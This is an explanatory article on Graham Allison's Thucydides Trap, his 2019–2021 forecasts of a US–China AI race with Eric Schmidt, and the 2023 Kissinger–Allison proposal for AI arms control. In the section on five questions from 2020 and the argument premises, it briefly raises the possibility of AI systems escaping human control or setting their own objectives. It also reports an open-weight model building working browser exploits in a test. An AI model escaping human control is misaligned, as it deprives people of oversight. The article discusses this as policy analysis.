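# Graham Allison on US–China AI rivalry and arms control

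## Who is Graham Allison, and what is the Thucydides Trap?

Graham Allison (born 1940) is an American political scientist at Harvard University who works on nuclear weapons, Russia, China and how governments make decisions. He coined the phrase "Thucydides Trap" for the increased danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one, and he applies it to China and the United States. Since 2020 he has written about artificial intelligence as part of the US–China rivalry, first with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and then with Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state. In October 2023 he and Kissinger proposed that the two countries begin AI arms control.

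According to his official profile, the Belfer Center's *Graham Allison*, Allison was "Founding Dean" of the modern Kennedy School, Harvard's school of government, from 1977 to 1989. The word "modern" matters because Don K. Price was dean before him. Allison also directed the Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, a research center within the school, from 1995 to 2017, but he did not found it. The center dates from 1973.

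His first book, *Essence of Decision* (1971), is a study of the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Allison argued that a government acts through agencies following their routines and officials bargaining, rather than like one person weighing options, so the result may be something nobody chose. The Association of Marshall Scholars' *Graham Allison* opens with a remark in which he traces self-defeating policies to "necessary compromises among parties within their government". If governments work this way, two that both want peace can still end up at war, and much of his later writing starts from that worry.

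He has also worked on nuclear weapons in government. He advised the secretary of defense under Ronald Reagan and was an assistant secretary of defense under Bill Clinton in 1993 and 1994. The Soviet Union had just broken up, leaving nuclear weapons in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus as well as Russia. The Belfer Center credits an effort he worked on with returning more than 12,000 tactical weapons from the former Soviet republics and eliminating more than 4,000 strategic warheads.

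### How the Trap works

Allison set out the idea in an essay for *The Atlantic* in September 2015 and at length in *Destined for War: Can America and China Escape Thucydides's Trap?* (2017). The name comes from the Greek historian Thucydides, who wrote that the rise of Athens, and the fear this caused in Sparta, made their war in the fifth century BC inevitable.

The mechanism starts with a fast change in relative power. Leaders of the ruling state grow afraid of losing their place, while leaders of the rising state come to think that others are holding them down. Each side then reads the other's defensive moves as threats. An accident, or a quarrel between smaller countries, can then set off a chain of responses that would not have started in calmer times, and that can lead to war even if neither of the main rivals wants one.

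Allison's favorite modern example is 1914. Germany was a rising rival to Britain and feared Russia's own rise. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* recounts that French money had paid for Russian railways that would cut Russia's mobilization to two weeks, while the German war plan assumed six. Many German leaders wanted to fight while they could still win. So when an assassin killed an Austrian archduke in Sarajevo, Germany promised to support whatever Austria-Hungary did to Serbia, and within five weeks most of Europe was at war. Allison thinks Taiwan is the issue most likely to start a war between the United States and China.

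The book's evidence is a case file of rivalries from the past 500 years in which a major rising power threatened to displace a major ruling one. Allison's team at Harvard found 16, of which 12 ended in war.

Allison writes that the stress of such a shift makes a violent clash "the rule, not the exception". This is a general claim about risk, and he does not treat the share of his cases that ended in war (12 of 16, or 75 percent) as the odds of a war between the United States and China. The title *Destined for War* suggests that war is certain, but the book's subtitle is a question and one of its four parts argues that war is not inevitable. According to the summary on the Belfer Center's site for the book, the aim is "not to predict the future but to prevent it".

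That makes the four peaceful cases as important to him as the 12 wars:

- Portugal and a rising Spain, late fifteenth century. After Columbus's first voyage both crowns claimed the new lands. The pope drew a dividing line, with the threat of excommunication behind it, and the two sides moved the line and settled in the Treaty of Tordesillas (1494).
- Britain and a rising United States, around the start of the twentieth century. Britain had rivals closer to home and gave way to American demands in the Western Hemisphere.
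- The United States and a rising Soviet Union, 1940s to 1980s.
- Britain and France and a reunified Germany, since the 1990s. German leaders put their country's strength into an integrated European economy and chose not to build armed forces to match it.

### The Cold War, and the terms of arms control

Of the four, Allison holds up the Cold War as the model for Washington and Beijing. It is also the only one in which both rivals had nuclear weapons pointed at each other. The United States and the Soviet Union fought proxy wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan and had several close calls, but their armies never fought each other openly. The Belfer Center notes in its case file that most historians credit the fear of nuclear destruction. Others point to distance, to reconnaissance that made dangerous misunderstandings less likely, or to limits that both sides recognized. The Center also cites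 a "culture of cooperation" around nuclear weapons, which began with the SALT agreements of 1972 and continued through the Reagan–Gorbachev summits of the 1980s.

Several terms from that period recur in the debate about AI. *Deterrence* means preventing an attack by threatening the attacker with harm greater than anything it could gain. *Mutual assured destruction* (MAD) is the extreme form, in which neither side can attack with nuclear weapons without being destroyed in return. MAD removes the reason for a deliberate attack but protects much less against false alarms, accidents and panicky decisions in a crisis, which are the dangers the Trap is about.

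*Arms control* is meant to fill that gap. Rivals accept limits on weapons or their use, by treaty or by tacit restraint, to make war less likely or less destructive. SALT, for instance, capped the number of missile launchers while the United States and the Soviet Union remained rivals and went on preparing for war.

Such limits do little if one side can cheat undetected, so they depend on *verification*, the means of checking that each party is keeping the agreement. For SALT, spy satellites could count missile silos. Verification matters more between great powers because no court has authority over them. At Davos in January 2026, Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, said on a panel with Allison that no neutral third party could enforce a deal between two superpowers, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *Graham Allison at Davos*.

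*Nonproliferation* means efforts to stop a dangerous technology from spreading to more states or to private groups. Allison's Pentagon work in the former Soviet republics was one such effort. He traces the international nonproliferation system to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and often points out that only nine states have nuclear arsenals although the technology is 80 years old.

Allison thinks the Cold War shows that two armed rivals can get through the Thucydides Trap without a war, and that arms control helped the United States and the Soviet Union do so. It is unclear how much a single historical case can prove.

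### Objections

Critics have challenged the list of cases first. In *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, the political scientist Richard Hanania criticizes it for unclear definitions, omitted variables (other causes of war left out of the count) and selection bias in the choice of cases.

Several cases in the file illustrate the trouble with definitions. The Hapsburgs appear as the rising power against France and as the ruling power against the Ottoman Empire, in wars that overlapped. Spain and Portugal count as a peaceful case, even though Portugal had fought Castile from 1475 to 1479 over Castile's union with Aragon, which made Spain a great power. The team classed this as a fight over an inheritance, according to a footnote. That may well be right, but classing it differently would raise the number of wars from 12 to 13. Reunified Germany rose under an American security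 guarantee, which according to the file "undoubtedly" influenced its restraint, and leaving that case out would make the count 12 wars in 15 cases.

Graduate students and faculty at New York University replicated Allison's study, beginning with 21 cases and then dropping three as religious or dynastic struggles with little bearing on the United States and China. One of the three was the Hapsburg rivalry with France, which Allison counts among his 12 wars.

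Allison concedes a good part of this. In an appendix to the book, "Seven Straw Men", he agrees that 16 cases are too few to support general laws and says he means to explore a pattern, not to supply a data set for statisticians. On the choice of cases, the Belfer Center has published its methodology and a list of candidates for a second phase, and invites readers to propose more. The Center's *Resources and Methodology* shows that the project was also still looking for ways to measure national power and exploring how changes in it are reflected in people's perceptions. This is a large gap, because the whole mechanism depends on fear. Allison's concession is reasonable, but if the cases are illustrations, "12 of 16" should not be treated as a probability, as it often is in public debate.

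A second criticism concerns Allison's reading of Thucydides. CIRIS's *Thucydides Trap*, a teaching article on international relations, says that Allison's version departs from the original text and oversimplifies how power changes hands. The Greek verb that many translators render as "made inevitable" is closer to "compelled", and Thucydides's first book includes long speeches in which Spartans and Athenians debate whether to fight. Donald Kagan, a Yale historian of the Peloponnesian War, argued in 1969 that Athenian power had stopped growing in the years before the war. Allison answers that "inevitable" was exaggeration for emphasis. This preserves his claim about the risk of war, but if Kagan was right, the Trap's original example fits it poorly.

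The most important objection for arms control came from Gao Zhikai, a professor at Soochow University and vice president of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing. In *高志凯：满足这两个前提，中美终将迎来“不可避免的和平”* (2026), an interview published on November 20 by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), Gao argued that every war in Allison's book was conventional. He said the book's conclusions might hold for states without nuclear weapons, but applying them to China and the United States is a fallacy. He also thinks the theory is harmful, because Americans who believe that war must come may decide to fight before China grows stronger.

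Gao is close to right about the wars. None of the 12 was between two nuclear powers. The last of them, the Pacific war, ended with atomic bombs that only one side had, and neither of the two rivalries since 1945 has led to war. But Allison also studied the Cold War, a rivalry between nuclear powers, and it supports only half of Gao's argument. Most historians credit nuclear fear with keeping the peace, as Gao would expect. Yet both superpowers were nuclear-armed in October 1962 and nearly went to war anyway, through the mixture of fear and misjudgment that Allison describes. The Toda Peace Institute's *China–US Relations After Trump’s Beijing Visit* points out that nuclear states can also fight on a smaller scale without escalating to nuclear war. So nuclear weapons seem to make all-out war less likely without preventing the crises and smaller conflicts that can lead to it. Gao's own argument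 for an "inevitable peace" relies on deterrence, since it calls for a strong China with a military that Americans know they cannot beat.

### Davos, and Xi Jinping's use of the phrase

Allison still sees the United States and China as Thucydidean rivals, but he has become somewhat more hopeful about the outcome. In *Averting the Grandest Collision of all time* (2023), he wrote that the two countries were "right on script" for such a rivalry. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he called the shift in power a structural reality that would "magnify misunderstandings, multiply miscalculations" (Xu, 2026, *Graham Allison Sees ‘Mutual Deterrence’ Stabilizing China-U.S. Relations*). But he also saw a new, economic source of stability.

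In 2025 President Donald Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 percent. China tightened its control over rare earths, metals used in magnets and many other products, which by Allison's account threatened the entire American economy. The two governments then agreed to a truce. Allison described the result as "a condition of mutual deterrence in which each party can do significant harm". He did not call this desirable, since it rests on each side threatening something horrible. China Daily quoted him as saying that a lasting "landing point" was unlikely. Asked to bet on the year ahead, he said a positive outcome was slightly more likely than not.

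The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose, because a country can survive economic damage and find other suppliers in time. In one of Allison's own cases, the United States cut off Japan's oil in August 1941, and Japanese leaders decided to attack Pearl Harbor. The dependence was mostly on Japan's side, whereas in 2025 the United States and China could each hurt the other. This may be why the 1941 episode ended in war and the 2025 one in a truce. Economic pressure therefore steadies a rivalry only under certain conditions.

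Chinese President Xi Jinping has used the phrase "Thucydides Trap" for years, according to Fortune (2026), and in 2026 he used it at three meetings with Trump. On May 14, in Beijing, he asked whether the two countries could "overcome the Thucydides Trap and create a new paradigm of major-country relations", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Allison welcomed the talks. He told the Chinese state broadcaster that both leaders recognized the danger of their rivalry spiraling into conflict, according to CGTN's *Graham Allison* (2026).

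At the White House on September 24, Xi turned the question into a statement. "The Thucydides Trap can be overcome," he said, according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), in a speech that also called for keeping AI under human control. Some Americans took this as an insult. Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, wrote that Xi means China is the rising power and the United States the declining one, in a comment collected in Hilden's *Trump labeled 'weird' as Xi delivers blunt warning right to his face*. McFaul has a point about the roles, since the phrase implies them whoever uses it. But Allison shares Xi's view that the trap can be escaped.

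The third occasion was a summit in Shenzhen on November 19, where Xi met both Trump and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin. Xi said there that the Trap was "by no means a destiny" (Xiong, 2026, *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump*). He was now applying the phrase to three countries, although Russia is neither the rising nor the ruling power in Allison's scheme. The joint declaration repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and it committed the three governments to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

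## What did he say about China's AI race, and was he right?

Between 2019 and 2021 Allison warned that China would overtake the United States in AI within a decade. He expected a narrow American lead for about five years, after which China would pull ahead quickly. By December 2026 the American lead was narrow, as he had expected, but China had not overtaken the United States in the most capable models. He also thought data would be China's great advantage, but computing power turned out to matter more, and the United States has far more of it.

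### The essay with Schmidt

Allison and Schmidt made their case in *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, published by the Belfer Center in August 2020. It repeats, almost word for word, an article that Allison had published under his own name about a year earlier in The National Interest, *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* In the earlier article, Allison thanked a technology leader who had "requested anonymity". Since the 2020 version lists Schmidt as a co-author, he was almost certainly the unnamed collaborator.

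Schmidt's name mattered because he was chairing the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to work out how the United States could keep its lead. The National Interest version names him as the commission's chair and quotes him as an authority. It ends with advice meant to help the commission, and readers could not know that Schmidt had probably contributed to that advice.

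The essay's main claim is that China was already a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in commercial and military uses of AI, and that Americans were wrong to think their lead was secure. Allison and Schmidt date the change to 2016, when a program from the AI company DeepMind beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. They call this China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Xi then set targets meant to make China dominant in AI by 2030.

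They supported the claim with six groups of indicators:

- Products: WeChat Pay had 900 million users in China, against 22 million for Apple Pay in the United States. Chinese consumers spent $50 by phone for every dollar Americans spent. In facial recognition, Chinese teams took the top five places in a 2018 international competition.
- Financial markets: nine of the world's 20 most valuable internet companies were Chinese, up from two five years earlier.
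- Research and patents: China filed 2.5 times as many AI patents as the United States in 2018. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, projected that China would lead in the most-cited 10 percent of AI papers in 2020 and in the top 1 percent by 2025.
- Competitions: Chinese students had won 84 gold medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics, and Americans 52.
- Talent: China produced 185,000 computer science graduates a year, and the United States 65,000.
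- National environment, meaning laws, public attitudes and government support: Chinese people willing to share personal data for health and safety outnumbered the unwilling five to one, while Americans split evenly.

This evidence is uneven. The payment figures count the people who use an app, and they relate to AI only indirectly, because payments produce customer data that AI systems can use to judge things like creditworthiness. Allison and Schmidt themselves say that raw patent counts need "a grain of salt". Computing power is not one of their six headings. They give hardware a short paragraph, in which they note that China had 219 of the 500 fastest supercomputers and the United States 116.

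### Data or talent

Allison and Schmidt thought China would have the advantage if companies spent the coming decade applying known AI methods widely (an "era of implementation"). Those methods work better with more data, and China had 1.4 billion people producing it, few legal limits on collecting it, and cheap labor to clean it up. They called China "the Saudi Arabia of the twenty-first century's most valuable commodity".

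If progress came instead from breakthroughs on the scale of deep learning, the United States would have the advantage. Half of the world's AI "superstars" worked for American companies, which could recruit from all 7.7 billion people on Earth, while China drew almost entirely on its own population.

The argument about talent had wide support. Nye (2021), a Harvard political scientist, recalled that Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's former prime minister, gave the same reason for doubting that China would surpass the United States.

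Critics contested the argument about data from the start. In *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, Vanian (2019) reported that Jeffrey Ding, who studied Chinese AI at Oxford, already thought China's abilities were exaggerated. Jason Matheny, who sat on Schmidt's own commission and directed CSET, a Georgetown University center that studies security and new technology, objected that data is not "a general-purpose resource". Footage from street cameras will train a system to recognize faces, but not to translate or write software. Cowhey and Shirk (2021), in *The Danger of Exaggerating China's Technological Prowess*, named Allison and gave his Saudi Arabia comparison as an example of the outdated analogies leading to bad policy.

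The critics were right about data. Most of the progress since 2020 has come from large language models, which learn mainly from text, much of it on the public web, so records of a billion phone payments are little help in training them. The 2020 essay does not discuss GPT-3, the model that showed how far this approach could go, though OpenAI had introduced it about two months before the essay came out. Allison and Schmidt had at least named the right condition, because the decade did bring a breakthrough, and American companies led it.

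Allison and Schmidt's strategy for winning followed from their argument about talent. Americans first had to recognize that they had a serious competitor. Since the United States could not match China's size, it should aim to be the smartest by recruiting the best people from everywhere. It should also build on the worldwide use of English and on American platforms such as Android and YouTube. And it should cooperate with China where neither country could protect itself alone, such as in limiting climate change or keeping a crisis over Taiwan or North Korea from becoming a war. They suspected that limiting "the unconstrained advance of AI" might be another such case.

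### The 2021 report and column

In December 2021 Allison and three co-authors published *The Great Tech Rivalry* (Allison, Klyman and colleagues, 2021), which compared the two countries in six technologies. On AI, they repeated that China was a "full-spectrum peer competitor" and would probably have the advantage in a decade of implementation.

They credit that phrase to Schmidt, and the footnote leads to the essay he wrote with Allison. They also quote a warning from Schmidt's commission that China could become the world leader within ten years, and Schmidt reviewed the draft. So the agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it looks. Matheny is also listed as a key source, but they kept the comparison with Saudi Arabia.

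Many of the indicators carried over from the essay, some with new figures:

| Indicator | Belfer Center essay, 2020 | Allison and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese mobile payments per American dollar | $50 | $150 |
| WeChat Pay users in China, Apple Pay users in the US | 900 million, 22 million | 900 million, 44 million |
| Chinese firms among the 20 most valuable internet companies | 9 | 7 |
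| Ten leading AI startups | 5 American, 5 Chinese | 7 American, 3 Chinese |
| Gold medals in informatics | China 84, US 52 | China 88, US 55 |

Both measures based on company values had moved toward the United States. Allison and colleagues still presented the seven internet companies as a gain for China, because six years earlier there had been only two.

They also changed the argument about breakthroughs, now giving the United States the advantage if progress came from leaps in "algorithms and hardware". The essay had not mentioned hardware at this point. They wrote that America still dominated semiconductors but that China "may soon catch up" in making and designing chips.

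That same month Allison and Schmidt repeated the warning in a Wall Street Journal column, excerpted in Slashdot's *China Will Soon Lead the US in Tech*. Much of the column's evidence was about manufacturing. China had made half of the world's computers and mobile phones the year before, while the United States had made 6 percent. On AI, they wrote that China was "ahead of the U.S. in crucial areas".

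### The forecast in late 2026

The central forecast was that the United States would "maintain a narrow lead over the next five years" and that China would "then catch up and pass us quickly thereafter". It appears in both the 2019 and 2020 versions, so the five years ended in 2024 or August 2025, depending on the version.

The best recent comparison is between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed ones, which their developers keep private. It works fairly well as a comparison of the two countries, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the day when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. By this measure, the best Chinese model on December 3, 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was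 93 days behind.

The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on November 4. Measured this way, the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so a single reading can mislead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap for 2026 at four months on its own index.

The race was even closer for a while in October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, scored 55 on another index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. That put it above the OpenAI and Google models in the comparison and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58.

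China is further behind in cyber ability, meaning skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK government's AI Security Institute tested two slightly older Chinese models and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). A model half a year behind can still be dangerous. In a controlled test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

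The gap in computing power is much larger. Bogaart and colleagues also report that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of China's largest AI data centers. It uses the cooling equipment visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could draw, and Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. The site's estimated capacity is equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7 percent of that of the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is rough, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000 chips, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

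China leads on other measures. Its best open-weight model is about three months ahead of the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, by Raschka's count. China is also adding enough electricity supply that it could help narrow the AI gap (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*). *Overcapacity is China’s biggest AI advantage*, an opinion article in Arab News, argues that China is also better placed to put AI into cheap, widely used hardware such as cars and drones. That is close to what Allison and Schmidt meant by implementation, and this part of their forecast may have held up best.

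The forecast about research papers is harder to judge. China passed the United States in overall AI citations in 2020, as Allison and colleagues noted, so the trend was real. But papers from 2025 have had little time to collect citations, so it is too early to say which country leads in the most-cited 1 percent.

So Allison and Schmidt were right that China is a peer of the United States in AI, which many Americans doubted in 2020, but their prediction that China would quickly pull ahead has not come true. Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that two countries only months apart are in practice in a "dead heat", which supports the first claim but not the second. Elsewhere in the essay, Allison and Schmidt set a longer deadline, saying China would overtake the United States "in the decade ahead", which runs until about 2030.

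A defender could add that the forecast applied only "on the current trajectory", and that the United States changed that trajectory in October 2022, when it began restricting exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This is a fair defense of the forecast but not of the strategy, because none of the essay's recommendations involved keeping chips from China.

### Brain power and computing power

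Allison and Schmidt wrote in the Belfer Center essay, "In AI, brain power matters more than computing power." But a lack of computing power has since held back Chinese companies. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers in July 2026, three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model, because it lacked the capacity to serve them (Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*).

Chips are the main cause of the shortage. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. They attribute much of this gap to American export controls and think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030. The essay correctly predicted that the United States would stay ahead in advanced semiconductors for the next decade, but it did not connect that lead to the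 AI race. The 2021 warning that China might soon catch up in chip design looks less accurate, because Nvidia's newest chips in Cottier and Bye's comparison are more than three times as powerful as the Huawei chips at the Chinese site.

The American advantage also depends on policy. The Council on Foreign Relations, which favors export controls, estimated that selling three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 (CFR).

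Still, the argument for brain power has some merit. The United States has received about seven times as much computing power as China since 2022, but its best public model is only about three months ahead. If computing power were all that mattered, the gap should be much wider, so Chinese engineers have evidently achieved a lot with less of it.

It is hard to tell how much of this is skill, because Chinese companies have also used American technology. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology newsletter, lists smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centers outside China, and the outputs of American models, which Chinese companies used to train their own. By his account, the US government and American AI companies acted against all three in November 2026. If the gap now widens, American technology probably explains much of China's success. If it stays at three or four months, Allison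 and Schmidt's remark will look more accurate than it does now.

### Is it a race?

Some critics reject the word "race" because China and the United States may not be pursuing the same goal. The Chinese scholar Huang Ping argues that China does not need to put breakthroughs first and should build on its strength in spreading applications through a huge market, according to Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*. Huang also warns against "technological nationalism" and pursuing complete self-sufficiency. A country following this advice could be content to stay a few months behind the best American models.

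The Belfer Center essay gives the critics some support, because it oddly counts the United States as behind in something it had decided not to do. Allison and Schmidt call facial recognition a Chinese victory, but they also write that the United States had conceded it over privacy concerns. They say the same of AI as a tool of government control, where America had "rightly chosen not to compete".

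Their best reply is that once one side uses AI to make decisions in combat, the other will have to do so too. A fighter pilot has to observe, orient, decide and act faster than the opponent, and AI can go through those steps many times faster than a person. The argument requires only that each government fears losing a battle to the other, whether or not they want the same kind of society or economy.

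That reply applies to weapons and hacking. It also applies to some of the civilian competition, since a model that writes good software can also be good at breaking into it, and a foreign government cannot easily tell which use its owners intend. It does not apply to phone payments or street cameras, which made up much of the essay's evidence that China was winning.

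## What does "The Path to AI Arms Control" propose, and what in it was new?

*The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) proposed that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping meet to discuss the dangers of AI, that scientists from both countries advise them, and that the United States impose safety rules on its own companies. It appeared in Foreign Affairs on October 13, 2023, about six weeks before Kissinger died. Most of its ideas were older. Allison had been asking since 2019 whether Cold War agreements could serve as a model for AI, and Kissinger had suggested a Biden–Xi conversation in 2022. The article added an argument for acting quickly, while only two countries could build the most advanced models, and a plan for what to do first.

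### Five questions from 2020

In the same essay in which they urged Americans to win the AI race, Allison and Schmidt listed five "unanswered questions" about where an unlimited race might lead. The list was already in The National Interest version of 2019, so Allison had arms control in view from the start. In the Belfer Center version the questions are:

- Could machines far smarter than people escape human control? Allison and Schmidt were "skeptical", but they had watched science fiction turn into fact faster than they expected.
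- Could an AI system left to itself develop small deviations that "cascade into catastrophic departures"? They took this worry from Kissinger and called it "Kissinger's Specter".
- Was this a second "Stimson moment"? In 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, suggested sharing the atomic bomb with the Soviet Union before the American monopoly ran out. Allison and Schmidt asked whether the United States and China should explore developing military AI together.
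- Would the race level off at something like mutual assured destruction (MAD)? They had "not been able to identify any analogous plateau".
- Did the two countries have shared interests that they had not yet recognized? Washington and Moscow had found some after several close calls, and set up a hotline, limited particular weapons and worked to keep nuclear weapons from other states and terrorists.

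The hardest question for anyone who wants to copy nuclear arms control is whether the advantage from better AI models will plateau. Once a superpower had enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and destroy the attacker, it gained little by building more, so it gave up little by accepting a limit. If a better AI model always brings a further advantage, neither side will reach a point where it gives up little by stopping.

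The Stimson question is the most radical, and an odd one for an essay about beating China. Allison and Schmidt saw no contradiction, because companies often cooperate with their rivals. Samsung was both Apple's great rival in smartphones and its largest supplier of parts. The comparison is limited, though, because Apple can sue Samsung if the parts don't arrive, and rival governments have no such remedy.

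### Kissinger's route to the subject

Kissinger became interested in AI by chance in about 2015, when he nearly skipped a conference session on the subject but stayed to hear a speaker describe a program that was teaching itself to play Go. He tells the story in *How the Enlightenment Ends* (The Atlantic, 2018), which is also the source of the question about cascading deviations. He thought AI was more likely to misinterpret human instructions, because it lacked context, than to turn on its makers. His example was Tay, a chatbot designed for friendly conversation that began making racist remarks. He also asked the US government to consider a presidential commission of "eminent thinkers".

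By November 2022, Kissinger was calling AI the new frontier of arms control. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*, Ignatius reported a talk in which Kissinger imagined Biden telling Xi that the two of them could destroy the world and that neither could gain a one-sided advantage. Kissinger suggested they start by agreeing not to fight a "high-tech war" against each other. Each government could then set up a small institution to warn its leader about the dangers, and the two could keep in touch.

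Allison had known Kissinger since taking his course at Harvard in 1965. In *How Henry Kissinger Shaped My Life* he recalls telling Kissinger that AI was "a bridge too far" for two people without technical training. Kissinger insisted, and Schmidt tutored them both. For two years Allison and Kissinger chaired a small seminar on what Allison calls the "Kissinger question" of whether and how anyone could constrain the most catastrophic uses of AI. Allison names five members, all from the technology industry that the article would later propose to regulate: Schmidt, Mustafa Suleyman, Reid Hoffman, Craig Mundie and James Manyika.

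### The argument

Kissinger and Allison's case rests on three premises:

1. AI that advances without limits could be catastrophic. They ask whether small groups could use it to make viruses that kill on a huge scale, and whether it could weaken nuclear deterrence. They concede that nobody can answer with confidence, but they think "enough is understood" to start making hard choices and revise them later.
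2. Deadly rivals have found shared interests before. The United States and the Soviet Union did so while racing to build weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people.
3. Only the United States and China have the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most advanced models.

Kissinger and Allison conclude that the two presidents have a "narrow window" in which to act. They argue that limits have to come before each country builds AI into its security system and before machines begin to set their own objectives. They note that some experts expected machines to do so within five years, or by late 2028.

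The Cold War premise is true, but it shows only that such agreements are possible. The argument depends more on the claim about two countries, because two parties can reach a deal more easily than twenty, and both lose if a dangerous technology spreads. But that claim is about *training* models, and Chinese companies now publish open-weight models for anyone to use. Nuclear states never gave their weapons away like this, so the shared interest in stopping the spread is weaker than in the 1960s.

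### The nuclear precedents

Kissinger and Allison begin their history with the failed Baruch Plan. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, considered Stimson's idea and concluded that a single international authority should own all atomic weapons. The United States would share its secrets and hand its bombs to a new United Nations body, and every country would give up the right to build weapons or make the material for them. President Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to the UN in 1946 to negotiate this. The Soviet Union rejected the plan outright and tested its own bomb three years later.

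The successes were narrower, and they worked in different ways.

Permissive action links are electronic locks that keep anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. American engineers invented them to prevent accidental or unauthorized launches. In his 2024 essay, Allison adds that once the United States had them, it wanted the Soviet Union to have them too, since a rogue Soviet officer could start a war that neither government wanted. This restraint needs no treaty and little verification, because each side has its own reasons to install the locks.

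**The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty** of 1972 limited defenses against missiles because a good defense makes attacking first more tempting. The attacker could destroy most of the other side's missiles on the ground and shoot down the few launched in response. Knowing this, the other side might decide to strike first in a crisis. Each country therefore accepted limits on its own defenses in exchange for limits on its rival's. Unlike the locks, this agreement needed verification.

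Kissinger and Allison consider the **Nonproliferation Treaty** of 1968 perhaps the most important precedent. By their count, 186 countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons. In 2024, Allison explained the superpowers' motive. Each would have liked most to be the only nuclear power, but preferred a world with two nuclear powers to a world with several, so both gained from keeping others out.

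Kissinger and Allison also mention a ban on atmospheric tests, which protected both populations from fallout, and an informal understanding that neither side would interfere with the other's surveillance. They don't mention that the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and, in 2019, from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which they also list as a success.

### Against a pause, a ban or a world authority

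Kissinger and Allison reject three proposals from 2023 that went much further: Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause in AI development, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to abolish the technology, and the psychologist Gary Marcus's call for a global body to control it. They argue that all three repeat nuclear proposals that failed, and that each would require the leading states to give up some of their sovereignty. They write that no great power has ever chosen not to develop a new technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. Even Britain and France, which had American protection, built their own nuclear weapons.

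This argument is persuasive against abolition and anything like the Baruch Plan, but less so against a pause, which two governments could agree on without handing power to anyone. The United States and the Soviet Union both stopped testing nuclear weapons from 1958 to 1961 without a treaty.

The "never" is also too strong. In 1969, when Kissinger was his national security adviser, President Nixon renounced biological weapons even though the Soviet Union might have been building them. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning the weapons in 1972 and then secretly ran a huge program to make them. So a great power can give up a technology that its rival might use, but Kissinger and Allison have good reason to worry about what the rival does next.

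Kissinger and Allison's own plan also ends with an international agency, comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. The IAEA inspects technology that states continue to own, whereas the Baruch Plan's authority would have owned it. Kissinger and Allison's agency would also come only after national rules and talks between the leading countries. Their disagreement with Marcus may therefore be mostly about how much power such a body should have, and when.

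### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

"History is not a cookbook," Kissinger and Allison write, and they give three ways in which AI is unlike the bomb.

Governments invented and owned nuclear weapons, but private companies are developing AI and are far ahead of any government effort. Kissinger and Allison expect these companies, which compete fiercely with one another, to give too little weight to national interests. Later, Kissinger and Allison welcome the same companies' sense of responsibility "to the country and humanity at large", citing voluntary guidelines and a joint pledge at the White House. Voluntary pledges are a weak protection if competition pushes companies to neglect the national interest, which is presumably why Kissinger and Allison go on to ask for mandatory rules.

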